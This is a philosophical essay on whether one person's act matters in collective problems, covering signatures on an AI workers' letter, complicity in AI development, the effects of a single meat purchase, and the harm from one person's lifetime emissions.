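Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees want tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. This is a more modest request than urging the government to slow AI down, which is how CNN's Hadas Gold described the letter, so someone who thinks development should go at full speed for now could sign too. Signing also didn't mean defying one's employer, at least at OpenAI. The company said it hoped to contribute to such work under American leadership, in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee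 Open Letter*.

The number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Election law sets how many votes a candidate needs, but no rule sets how many signatures will persuade a government to act. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that officials will act only if the total reaches some number between 1,001 and 2,000, with each number equally likely. If the final total falls in this range, each signature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive. That is a much better chance than most voters have, but the result might be government support for developing some tools, which is still far from preventing a catastrophe. And if officials care only that Amodei and Pachocki signed, another engineer's signature has no chance of persuading them.

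Officials might instead treat the signatures as evidence of what insiders believe. They would then learn far more from the first hundred than from the fourteenth hundred, unless the new names came from a company or team where nobody had signed before. A signature could also matter inside the company. If an engineer is the third of ten people on her team to sign, the fourth may find it easier to raise a concern at work, which could affect a decision even if nobody in Washington reads her name.

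Brennan's point about bad votes applies here, because a badly designed system for pacing AI could hold back careful companies more than reckless ones. If the engineer thinks the tools would probably do good, the small chance that her name helps justifies the minute it takes to sign. But signing may not be enough, because by the standard of Nye and colleagues she has stronger reason to spend her evenings working out how governments could verify a slowdown, if she has the skills and few others are doing it.

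The engineer may also wonder whether she can sign and keep building the systems that worry her. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view she presumably can, just as a driver can campaign for a carbon tax and still go for a Sunday drive. Kahn's view would require more than her signature if serious harm is imminent, governments will not act in time, and refusing the work could help prevent the harm.

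## Virtue, integrity and complicity

An engineer who signs a letter about the dangers of AI and then goes back to building it may feel that something is wrong, even if her work makes no difference. Some philosophers think this feeling can be justified. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a single act changes nothing, and look for a reason in the agent's character or her relation to the people she acts with.

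### Traits that do not depend on what others do

Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, argues that even utilitarians, who care only about producing the best results, should approach climate change through character rather than calculation. He imagines deciding whether to drive his 1957 Chevrolet to a meeting of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Driving will not change the climate, and leaving the car at home may make him late, so he drives. Every person and every nation can reason this way, so calculation leads to "a downward spiral of non-cooperation" (quoted in Sandberg 2011, *My Emissions Make No Difference*).

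Jamieson proposes uncoupling one's behaviour from other people's. A temperate person, for example, consumes little whether or not her neighbours do. His green virtues also include humility towards nature, mindfulness of the distant effects of one's acts, and cooperativeness. Sandler (2009), in *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, uses the same kind of problem to choose between moral theories. Solving many environmental problems takes an enormous number of people, each contributing almost nothing. If virtue-centred theories explain better than Kantian or utilitarian ones why each person should contribute, that is a reason to prefer them.

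Jamieson's argument has a gap. A population of temperate people would emit far less, but a utilitarian deciding whether to become temperate controls only her own emissions. A lifetime of restraint is more than one skipped drive, but if the sceptic is right that even fifty years of Sunday drives do no harm, her becoming temperate will do no good. She would have to show that her example spreads or that her lifetime emissions matter, and either claim would dispute the inefficacy argument's premise that one person makes no difference. A utilitarian also still has to calculate which traits produce good results before she can decide which are virtues. Jamieson credits this point to the philosopher James Griffin and accepts that it is to some extent a problem for any theory that takes both character and consequences seriously.

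Someone who values virtue for its own sake doesn't need these calculations. But Sandberg doubts that a virtuous person would refuse to drive or fly when it does no harm. Such a refusal could show detachment from the real world, and Johnson suspects it may reflect more concern for one's own soul than for practical results. Sandberg does think it shows bad character to use the inefficacy argument as an excuse for doing nothing. A better person who accepted the argument would look for something more effective to do. This is sensible, but it gives the Sunday driver no reason to stay at home. Dieveney (*The Utilitarian's Global Warming Problem*, 2024) also finds Jamieson's green virtues inadequate, and proposes that utilitarians become "social identity theorists" instead.

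### Commitments and conduct

Marion Hourdequin argues in "Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations" (2010) that a person of integrity makes her political commitments and her conduct fit together, so someone who campaigns for lower emissions has a reason to lower her own. Sinnott-Armstrong, by contrast, thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal.

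Whether Sinnott-Armstrong's drive shows a lack of integrity depends on what he is committed to. A shopkeeper can campaign for a law that closes every shop on Sundays and still open hers until it passes without lacking integrity, because she never thought one open shop did harm. Sinnott-Armstrong can defend his drive in the same way. A campaigner who believes each person should avoid contributing to climate change cannot use this defence.

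Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, draws on two related accounts. Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that people who want an organisation to sell its shares in a wicked business, even if the sale will have little influence, want to avoid the taint of dirty hands. He explains this taint as a tension between their moral identity and what they choose to be associated with. Marina Oshana similarly appeals to living authentically, in keeping with one's commitments. These considerations can be important to the person who has them, but they are about her, and a shopper who cites only her own authenticity when she refuses clothes made by slaves seems to overlook the harm to the slaves.

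### Taking part in what a group does

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts from what the group does. On his account, as Nefsky explains in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, people act together when each intends to do his or her part in a shared project. Each is then an "inclusive author" of what they do and can say "We did it." Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but he may owe the gardener an apology because he took part in the picnic that caused the damage. Katz discusses a graver example of Kutz's, the air crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. Each crew member shares responsibility for the destruction even if it would have been just as bad without him.

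The picnic example also shows a limit of the account, because a person can owe a response to a harm without having acted wrongly. Unlike the friend, the bomber could expect the harm. A defender of Kutz can say that we ought not to become authors of a harm we expect, but a sceptic will ask why authorship matters if it changes nothing for the victims.

Another difficulty is that most drivers have no shared project. Kutz calls climate change an unstructured harm. According to Sandberg, Kutz suggests that drivers often do intend to belong to a group whose way of life is inconsistent with environmental responsibility. This seems strained, since a nurse driving to a night shift may intend only to get to work.

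Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren therefore drop the intention in "Participation and Superfluity" (2020). On their account, which Nefsky quotes, you participate in a group that causes an outcome if two conditions hold:

1. Your act adds to an underlying dimension.
2. Because enough others add to it too, that dimension causes the outcome.

On the participation view, you have a reason to take part in what a group does if the group benefits people, and a reason not to if it harms them. The nurse participates in warming the planet because her car emits greenhouse gas, whatever she intends. The view originally counted merely possible groups as well. Nefsky objects that this would give the nurse a reason not to walk down her own quiet street, since people would be crushed if the whole city did so at once. Wieland stopped counting merely possible groups in 2022.

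### Complicity by purchase

Katz thinks buying something can make a person complicit even if she joins no group. Bob sells embroidered dresses from a cart in a mall, and tells a customer, Aisha, that his slaves make them. If she walks away, he may notice the lost income. Another shopper, Carla, finds similar dresses at Big Box, a national chain, and learns online that slaves made those too. Big Box expects some dresses to go unsold, so it won't respond to one sale more or less. It would be strange if Aisha could avoid complicity in slavery by shopping at the larger store.

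Katz uses Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition of complicity, on which a person is complicit if she voluntarily and causally contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. Suppose Big Box would drop the dresses if it sold fewer than ten thousand a year, and a million other people buy one. Carla's purchase makes no difference, but Katz argues that it still contributes. In a parallel case, ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, and all the rocks hit him at once, though ten would have been enough to kill him. No single throw made the difference, yet it is hard to believe that none of the throwers caused his death.

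Katz supports this verdict with a test that counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without it. Suppose a measure needs three votes and A, B, C and D all vote for it. A's vote was not necessary, because the other three would have been enough. But it is still a cause, because A, B and C are enough to pass the measure and B and C alone are not. Carla's purchase is a cause in the same way, because she and any 9,999 other buyers are enough to keep the dresses on sale, and those 9,999 alone are not. Rivers, in *Against Making a Difference*, defends a similar test and applies it to officials who sell arms to a state that targets civilians. On this test, the officials contribute to war crimes even if a competitor would otherwise have made the sale.

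A person can be complicit without doing something seriously wrong. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, so a tiny contribution to even a terrible wrong may not count for much. If Carla could buy an equally nice dress from a fair supplier at the same price, she should. But Katz allows that buying the cheaper dress might not be wrong, all things considered, if the fair one costs three times as much, her family has little money, and she wants the dress for her daughter's first day at school.

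Katz adds a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the contribution. If Carla knowingly contributes when she could avoid it at a reasonable cost, her choice can express disregard for the slaves, even if they never hear of it. Katz regards this as an offence rather than a clear moral wrong, and accepts that buying the cheap dress might be justified if she gave the savings to an effective charity. This view of Carla is plausible, but much milder than the word "complicity" suggests.

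### The useless quarter and the banner

Nefsky thinks such replies either assume the act is useful or fail to explain why anyone should do that particular act. Suppose someone in the desert asks why she should give up her pint of water if it will make no difference. Kutz can answer that she would be doing her part to relieve the men's thirst. But she doubts that pouring in her pint helps relieve it, so she will also doubt that it is her part. Nefsky compares her to Small, a man with the muscles of a two-year-old, whose companions are pushing a car up a hill. If he pushes too, the car goes no faster and nobody else's work gets easier. It makes little sense to tell him to push because that is his share of the task. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. It affects appeals to virtue too, because giving away water that helps nobody seems more wasteful than generous.

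Kutz sometimes allows that doing one's part can be a matter of expression, so the woman might pour her water to show solidarity. But she could also keep the water and hold up a supportive banner. The disconnect problem is that showing solidarity does not explain why each person should do the sort of thing that would relieve the men if enough people did it, since a banner would show it equally well. Giving up water may prove her sincerity better than a banner would, but she would give up just as much by pouring it onto the sand.

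Wieland and van Oeveren avoid the superfluity problem in its original form, because a pint adds to the water in the cart whether or not it is useful. Nefsky uses the hikers at the vending machine to argue that merely adding to a quantity gives nobody a reason to act. A bar costs four dollars, so the five-dollar bill buys one bar, the ten-dollar bill buys two, and both together buy three. Adding the quarter doesn't buy another bar in any of these cases. But it does add to the money in the machine, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's account its owner would participate in feeding the hikers and has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this no more plausible than saying that a passer-by with no money has a reason to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers eat them.

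The account also faces the disconnect problem, because someone who adds a drop to the cart participates just as much as someone who adds a pint. If neither contribution does any good by itself, participation gives people no more reason to add a pint than a drop. But if everyone adds only a drop, the men will stay thirsty.

A defender could say that the relevant quantity is food, and the quarter adds none. Nefsky replies that we can change the example so that two people each give a cup of rice and a third gives a hundredth of a grain. In Wieland's 2022 revision, the reason to participate is stronger the more likely the group is to succeed. But then the reason is strongest when success is certain, which is when another pint is most obviously pointless. Wieland also appeals to what participating expresses. Yet someone who keeps a quarter because she knows it won't buy anything shows no lack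 of concern for the hikers. Nefsky has the impression from their correspondence that Wieland still hopes to save the expressive reason by defining participation better.

Katz's test for causes gives a better result for the quarter. The bills are enough to buy every bar the hikers get, so the quarter is not a necessary part of any sufficient set of payments, and it is not a cause. But by the same test, Parfit's fifth rescuer is a cause of saving the miners, because she and any three of the others would have been heavy enough to work the lift. Being a cause in this way gives her hardly any reason to join them when she could save ten people elsewhere.

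Causing harm may be different. If one gunman is certain to shoot a man dead, it still seems wrong for a second gunman to shoot him at the same moment, even if the victim will suffer no more. Nefsky treats this, like George's case, as a separate problem. Her banner objection is also less damaging here. If a torturer has a reason not to be one of a victim's torturers, he can't satisfy it by turning the dial while holding up a sign against torture. Complicity therefore explains why people should stay out of harmful projects better than participation explains why they should join good ones.

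Still, adding to a harmful quantity doesn't always make a person complicit. In another of Nefsky's examples, villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A bystander who gets into the water to save him raises its level by an amount that could not possibly matter, and the bystander plainly isn't taking part in the murder.

If pouring a pint could help the men, the other reasons apply without difficulty, because someone who kept her pint would leave the work to others and could hardly claim to care much about the men. Nefsky accepts such reasons in addition to an instrumental one. They may be most useful when the instrumental reason is real but small, as it may be in the case of Carla's dress.

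### George and the AI researcher

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams makes George's choice harder by giving him children to support and having an older chemist tell him that the other candidate would pursue the weapons research with greater zeal. If the older chemist is right, George can make the results slightly better by taking the job. Williams objects that utilitarianism treats George's deepest convictions as just one more thing to weigh, and makes him as responsible for what the other candidate would do as for what he does himself. This objection does not require that refusing would prevent any weapons from being made.

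A researcher at an AI company may be in a similar position. Suppose she thinks the company's work could cause a catastrophe, but knows the company could easily replace her. Kutz's account fits her much better than it fits a driver, because she and her colleagues intend to build the same system. Katz notes that on this account all of Big Box's employees bear some responsibility for the business's foreseeable wrongs, including the slavery, though some may bear more than others. They don't have to want anyone to be enslaved, and the AI company's staff can likewise share responsibility for a catastrophe they could foresee, even if none of them wanted it.

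Complicity also requires that the company be doing wrong, which is less obvious than in the case of slavery. The company may be doing nothing wrong if it takes every reasonable precaution and the risk is very small, but it surely is if it is gambling with everyone's lives to get ahead of its rivals. How complicit she is then depends on what she contributes. A researcher who finds a way to train more powerful systems contributes more than someone who runs the payroll. A customer who pays for a chatbot each month is more like Carla, and is only slightly complicit.

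If the researcher resigns and warns the public, she may influence colleagues and officials, so leaving could do some good even if the company replaces her at once. If she leaves quietly and someone equally able replaces her, her reasons for leaving have to be integrity and avoiding complicity. These may be reason enough. It is hard to see how anyone could feel at peace spending her working life on something she believes may kill everyone. But she should not suppose that leaving quietly has made a catastrophe less likely.

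Some people join AI companies to make the work safer, as George might take the job to keep out his zealous rival. Good intentions do not automatically remove complicity. Katz describes an agency that gives a government money for the arts while the government carries out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because the gift lends legitimacy to what the government does as a whole. A safety team can lend legitimacy in a similar way if its presence reassures customers and regulators about a system it has not managed to make safe.

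But complicity can be outweighed, and a safety researcher who prevents dangerous releases has a much better excuse than Carla. The researcher's excuse is weak if the company ignores her findings. Integrity may even favour taking the job if that is the best way to act on her commitment to preventing a catastrophe. Integrity counts against staying once she believes her work no longer serves that purpose. Since her salary and friendships will make this hard to admit, she would do well to decide in advance what would make her leave.

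These accounts have much less to offer someone outside the industry. A teacher who has never worked for an AI company or paid one is not complicit in what AI companies do, so complicity gives her no reason to donate to safety research or retrain as a researcher. Integrity gives her a reason only if she is already committed to preventing a catastrophe. Compassion may move her to help somebody, but it doesn't settle whether she should give to AI safety or to a malaria charity. Kutz could say that a donation would make her part of the effort to prevent a catastrophe, but she would still want to know whether her money would help. Complicity also gives the researcher who resigns little reason to do more. Once she has left, she is no longer taking part, even if she never does anything else about the danger.

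## Does one purchase change how many animals are raised?

Katz stipulates that Big Box, the chain that sells Carla her dress, ignores one sale more or less. The expected-value case against buying meat depends on whether real businesses do the same. Kagan's result of one extra chicken per purchase assumed that the shopper doesn't know where the thresholds are. Budolfson argues that she usually knows enough to expect a far smaller effect.

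### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. For many years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. So if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month, one more customer will cross the threshold and cause him to print 5,000 extra next month.

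Budolfson says only that the chance of this is dramatically lower than 1 in 5,000. To put a number on it, suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which roughly fits Richard's record. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean:

chance that exactly 18,000 others buy ≈ 1 in 80 billion

expected number of extra shirts ≈ 5,000 × 1/80 billion ≈ 0.00000006

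The average effect of a purchase is more than one shirt, since Richard prints 20,000 for about 15,000 customers and would presumably print none if nobody bought any.

The first estimate is tiny largely because the bell curve makes extreme results very rare. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the shirts become a craze and sales fall between 16,000 and 26,000, with every total equally likely. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about one in a million, and the expected effect is 0.005 shirts. That is about 80,000 times the first estimate, but still far less than one shirt.

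Budolfson thinks the reliability of a buffer matters more than its size. Richard usually has room for about 3,000 more sales before he reaches the threshold. If the standard deviation of his sales were also 3,000, a purchase would have an expected effect of about 0.4 shirts. But if the standard deviation were only 100, a buffer of 600 would make it almost impossible for one purchase to be decisive. Even modest waste in the meat trade could therefore block the effect of a purchase, if the waste is reliable. Some meat goes out of date in wholesalers' lockers and on supermarket shelves, and ends up as dog food or animal feed. Budolfson argues that some such waste reliably occurs at every stage between the shopper and the farm.

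He makes the same claim about electricity. When someone turns off the lights at home, he says, the power company cannot measure the difference, so the expected effect on power production is essentially zero. The example does not support his claim, because the energy a lamp uses has to come from somewhere. If the generators do not respond at once, they slow down very slightly, and someone must later burn fuel to restore their speed, so this buffer, like any other that has to be refilled, delays the effect without removing it.

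### Ranchers and the price of cattle

Budolfson also argues that a purchase would hardly change how many cattle are raised even if its effect did reach the farm. Suppose that buying some beef somehow raised the price of cattle by one cent at the feedlots, where ranchers sell them for fattening. He says that ranchers who own their land give more weight to their finances, the cost of feed and how many cattle the land can support than to so small a change in price. Once they decide to invest in cattle, they tend to raise as many as they can afford and accept whatever price they get. If conditions worsen, many of them feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Ranchers who graze cattle on government land need permits, which are scarce, and holding one usually makes sense only if they graze the maximum number it allows.

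This plausibly describes what a rancher does in a given year. But Budolfson gives no figures for how herds respond to prices, and Hedden points out that consequentialists also care about the longer run. If profits fall, fewer people will take up ranching, some ranchers may switch to sheep and sell the wool, and those who stay will have less money for next year's herd. Budolfson's ranchers have already decided that cattle are a good investment, and Hedden objects that what consumers buy can affect that decision.

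McMullen and Halteman (2018) explain in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that most producers will absorb a small fall in price and carry on. But in a competitive industry with low profits, some producers are always close to quitting, and a slightly lower price can make one of them leave. Many chicken farmers, for example, have heavy debts and raise birds for large companies on short contracts. If people buy less chicken, a farmer may have to wait longer for her next flock or go a season without a contract.

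The permits give Budolfson a better argument. If the government fixes the number of permits and ranchers always use all of them, lower demand may reduce what a permit is worth without reducing the number of cattle. Chicken sheds have no such limit, so his evidence from ranching supports his conclusion less well for chicken than for beef raised on government land.

### Waste does not remove the threshold

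Hedden's main reply is that buffers move the thresholds but do not remove them. If slack makes thresholds rarer, crossing one may also have a larger effect. Budolfson denies that the effect always grows in proportion, and Richard's case shows that the expected effect can be tiny. But Richard's customers know both his usual sales and his threshold. Hedden says he does not know even roughly how many chickens people eat worldwide each year, and that not even experts could say where the thresholds for long-run production lie. McMullen and Halteman add that a shopper who sees meat going to waste cannot tell which side of a threshold her shop is on. The waste might mean that the shop has been ordering too much and is about to cut back.

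This reply is incomplete, because a shopper could know that a threshold is far away without knowing any figures, just by knowing that managers choose their buffers so that ordinary sales never reach one. Hedden considers this possibility but sees little reason to think that farming works this way, since many producers act independently and none controls the total.

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) uses two imaginary stores to help explain when waste matters. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month. ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell, so it wastes far more, but a sale affects both stores' orders in the same way. Suppose both forecast sales by averaging the last ten months. If a customer decides not to buy a chicken, each of the next ten forecasts falls by a tenth of a chicken, so either store orders one fewer chicken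 in total over those ten months. If chickens come in crates, most of these orders will stay the same, but there is a small chance that one will be a whole crate smaller.

Richard is therefore unusual because he prints the same number of shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000, not because he wastes some. Budolfson imagines factory farmers in a utilitarian society who raise even more animals and waste more meat so that nobody's purchase has any effect. But wasting more meat would not achieve this unless the farmers also stopped adjusting production to sales.

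McMullen and Halteman argue that real companies behave more like ProdigalCo. Supermarket checkouts record each sale and automatically order replacements. Large distributors know how fast chickens are selling across their networks and use this to decide how many birds their farmers should raise. Companies have good reason to do this, because margins are low and unsold meat loses money. McMullen and Halteman also note that an unsold chicken remains in stock and may affect a later order, whereas nobody can carry a vote over to the next election. (Budolfson stipulates that Richard's shirts fall apart after a month, so he cannot carry any over.) This point is stronger for frozen chicken than for fresh, since stores cannot carry over birds they throw away.

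They also estimate the size of a threshold. A large chicken farm raises about 329,000 birds a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery of birds to one farm by a day, they say, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. This shows how a purchase might reach a farm, but it isn't independent evidence that the expected effect is one bird, because only the figure of 900 birds comes from industry data. The 1 in 900 chance assumes that the shopper is equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, which Budolfson disputes.

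### How small an effect would still matter?

A shopper can judge whether a purchase is wrong without knowing exactly how many animals it adds. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, point out that a purchase is wrong on the expected-value view only if the expected harm is greater than what the buyer gains over her best alternative. If buying a chicken leads to 0.76 more birds, the purchase is wrong as long as a bird's suffering is at least about 1.3 times as bad as the buyer's gain is good. The suffering would have to be 100 times as bad if the effect were 0.01 birds, which Hedden thinks may still be enough, and more than 16 million times as bad if the effect were as small as that of buying one of Richard's shirts on the first estimate. Someone who thinks six weeks of suffering is much worse than missing a few chicken dinners can therefore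 still conclude that the purchase is wrong if there is a good deal of slack in the supply chain, but not if there is as much as in Richard's case.

An example from Andrew Chignell falls between these extremes. His imaginary "Kantian Chicken Factory" orders a million chickens every month for just under 20 million sandwiches. It changes the order only if sales leave a range 100,000 sandwiches wide, and for ten years they never have. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that the expected effect of buying is still more than 0.08 chickens per 20 sandwiches, presumably because ten steady years don't rule out a change next month. Buying the sandwiches would then be wrong if a chicken's suffering is more than about 12 times as bad as eating 20 sandwiches is good. They concede that a hundred steady years would help Chignell's case.

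### What economists estimate

Economists can estimate how much production falls when many people buy less. The main figures come from *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011) by F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, two agricultural economists, and combine two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Both matter because meat gets cheaper when some people stop buying it, so others buy more. In the simplest version of the calculation, treating both elasticities as positive numbers,

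fall in output per unit not bought = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country eats 200 million chickens a week and some shoppers decide to buy 2 million fewer. The supply elasticity is 1.5 and the demand elasticity is 0.5. The price settles 0.5 per cent lower. At that price, other shoppers buy 500,000 more chickens, an increase of 0.25 per cent, and farmers produce 1.5 million fewer chickens, a decrease of 0.75 per cent. Output therefore falls by 0.75 chickens for each one the first group gives up.

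Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reproduces Norwood and Lusk's results from a draft of the book:

| If someone gives up | Total consumption falls by |
|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 pounds |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 pounds |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 pounds |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 pounds |
| One egg | 0.91 eggs |

Isaacs and colleagues report that the average American eats 94.3 pounds of chicken a year. If someone who ate that much stopped, total consumption would fall by about 72 pounds a year, and other people would eat the remaining 22 or 23 pounds.

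Some of the figures may have changed before publication, but Isaacs and colleagues cite the same 0.76 for chicken from the published book, and it still seems to be the standard estimate. Someone who asked online *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* also arrived at 0.76 after writing to Tomasik.

The figure could be higher in the long run. Farmers can do little about birds they have already raised, but over several years they can build sheds or leave the business. In the formula, raising the supply elasticity from 1.5 to 10 increases the result from 0.75 to 0.95. McMullen and Halteman therefore expect production to change by nearly one chicken for each chicken bought. The online essay *How much does consumption affect production?* defends a similar starting assumption. But McMullen and Halteman admit in a note that there are no accurate long-run studies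 of particular industries. Scarce land could keep the figure lower for beef, and cheaper feed could do the same for chicken, since feed prices fall when farmers raise fewer birds.

The number of animals raised also depends on how much meat each one yields. According to figures in *Counting Your Chickens*, the American population grew by 19 per cent between 1997 and 2017, and the average person ate 28 per cent more chicken. Total consumption therefore rose by about half, but the number of chicks hatched for meat rose by only 16 per cent. Producers were getting more meat from each bird. If producers respond to higher demand partly by raising heavier birds, a purchase would lead to fewer extra birds than the 0.76 figure implies, though the heavier birds might suffer more.

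A purchase can also have indirect effects. McMullen and Halteman suggest that people who give up meat encourage shops to stock alternatives, which get cheaper as more people buy them. The philosopher Ted Warfield observes that paying a phone bill also supports factory farms, since the phone company's workers eat chicken. In reply, McMullen and Halteman estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs, or $3.45 on the least favourable figures they found. Buying $100 worth of chicken therefore does far more for the industry.

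### From a million purchases to one

We can't infer the effect of one purchase from a market-wide elasticity alone. If 5,000 more people bought Richard's shirts every month, he would print 5,000 more, one for each new customer. Yet a single new customer would have almost no expected effect. The estimates for meat could have the same problem, because they describe changes in the whole market. For example, *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood 2009) studies how "sizable demand shifts" away from meat would affect the price of corn, not the effect of one person skipping a steak.

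Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments that a typical chicken purchase is not like this. In the first, they imagine a million extra purchases spread across the United States over a week. Total sales would rise by only about half a per cent. The average supermarket, which sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week, would sell fewer than three more. If the million purchases together lead farmers to raise 760,000 more birds, each purchase adds 0.76 birds on average. One purchase could have a far smaller expected effect only if it differed greatly from most of the others. A shopper who works at the store and knows its ordering policy might have reason to think her purchase is different. But for most people, it would be strange if buying a chicken mattered much more when the store sold three extra birds that week, or when stores on the other side of the country were busier.

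Their second argument allows production to rise in large jumps. Suppose a shopper's best guess is that Americans will eat 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even if production jumps only once in every million purchases, she has no idea where in that million she is. Isaacs and colleagues prove that her expected effect must then be close to the average effect of a million purchases. The gap depends on how likely the total is to fall within the most probable stretch of a million chickens, which here is 0.04. Allowing that a million purchases might add up to two million birds, they get a minimum of

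0.76 − (0.04 × 2) = 0.68 birds

They do not mean this figure literally, but their argument explains why Richard is different. His customers can predict his sales to within about a thousand, and it would take several thousand extra sales to change what he prints.

They also answer the worry that information gets lost on its way to the farm. Suppose shops send changes to their orders by carrier pigeon, and only one in ten arrives. The wholesaler passes them on by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. A single purchase would then have a hundredth of its normal effect, but so would each of a million purchases. Since large changes in buying do affect production, such losses can't be reducing the effect of one purchase to almost nothing.

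These arguments make it likely that buying a factory-farmed chicken causes, in expectation, a substantial fraction of another bird to be raised. They are weaker if the system doesn't respond to small changes but does respond to large ones. Isaacs and colleagues assume that the number of chickens people buy is independent of where the thresholds are, which would be false if companies kept resetting their thresholds to stay clear of expected sales. Still, shops reorder constantly, so a company that ignores a few missing sales this week may notice if they continue. This makes the problem different from that of a climate threshold that the world crosses only once.

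### Evidence that would settle it

A supermarket chain could test the first link, between purchases and store orders, by having researchers buy five extra chickens a week at randomly chosen stores. If orders at those stores rose by about five a week on average compared with the other stores, Budolfson would be wrong about shops. If they barely rose, he would be right, at least for changes that small. The researchers wouldn't need to know where any threshold was, because the average across many stores would include the rare cases in which a few extra sales led a store to order another crate.

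Wholesalers' records could show whether small changes in shops' orders alter how much wholesalers buy from processors, or only how much meat they sell off for dog food. The last link is the hardest to study because researchers would have to compare processors' orders with the number of chicks sent to farms, the length of the gaps between flocks and the number of farmers who lose contracts. They would also need several years of data to detect decisions to build or close sheds. Supermarkets and poultry companies must already hold much of this information, but they have little reason to publish it.

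## How much harm do one person's lifetime emissions do?

Estimating the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is in some ways easier than estimating the effect of buying a chicken. The gas stays in the air long enough to mix around the globe, so it makes little difference where someone emits it, and its effect doesn't depend on whether a manager responds. But much of the harm will come decades or centuries later, and its size depends on how warm the world becomes. Estimates of the harm from one person's lifetime emissions range from a few months of lost life to the death or severe suffering of one or two people.

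### Dividing up the total

The philosopher John Nolt made the best-known estimate in "How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?" (2011). According to Nye, Nolt put an average American's lifetime emissions at 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, explains how Nolt estimated the number of victims. Nolt took the average American's share of total emissions to be about one two-billionth, and supposed that climate change would cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years. That works out to one victim per average American, or one to two once Nolt allows for uncertainty.

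Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, objects that Nolt's answer depends on a number of victims for which he gives no argument. Cullity starts instead from estimates that climate change caused 150,000 deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010, when it also seriously affected 325 million people. Assuming that warming stops at 1.8 °C above pre-industrial levels, he extends the trend to 540,000 deaths a year and multiplies by a thousand years to get 540 million deaths. Someone in a high-emitting country, with a share of one two-billionth, therefore causes an expected harm of about a quarter of a death. The same method gives 290 "serious effects", each meaning that someone needs emergency help or loses much of their livelihood.

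Cullity considers this a lower bound, because the estimates he starts from leave out many kinds of harm. But his figure depends heavily on counting harm over a thousand years, and counting only the first 80 would give about 0.02 deaths. He also makes no allowance for future people removing the gas, arguing that the possibility of others averting a danger doesn't excuse creating it. That is a fair point about excuses, but expected harm is a forecast, so it should account for what other people will probably do.

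In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, the philosopher John Broome (2012) measures the harm in lost life instead of deaths. He uses a rough calculation by David Frame of Victoria University in New Zealand. An average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, warming the atmosphere by half a billionth of a degree. Using the World Health Organization's predictions of climate deaths, Broome estimates that this will shorten other people's lives by some months in total, or a day or two for each year of emissions.

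Broome's later figures vary more. In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), he estimates that an average American's emissions take six or seven years of other people's lives if the world does very little about climate change, but only about half a year if it makes a moderately strong effort. In *The focus on emissions*, part of a 2023 essay on utilitarianism, he gives about four hours of life per tonne, or three months for the 560 tonnes that a typical European emits in a lifetime. He worked backwards from a study that had published only the monetary value of the lost years, and he calls the result very rough.

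### What one more tonne adds

Nolt and Cullity calculate an average effect. A marginal estimate compares the world as it would otherwise be with the same world plus one tonne. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, does this with a standard model of the economy and the climate, to which he adds a formula for how warming changes death rates. He based the formula on three large studies, chosen from a hundred candidates. For each year from 2020 to 2100, the model calculates

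extra deaths = rise in the death rate per extra degree × extra warming from the tonne × deaths expected anyway

On a path that leads to 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, these add up to 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. If the world cuts emissions enough to hold warming to 2.4 °C, the figure is 0.000107, or one death for every 9,318 tonnes.

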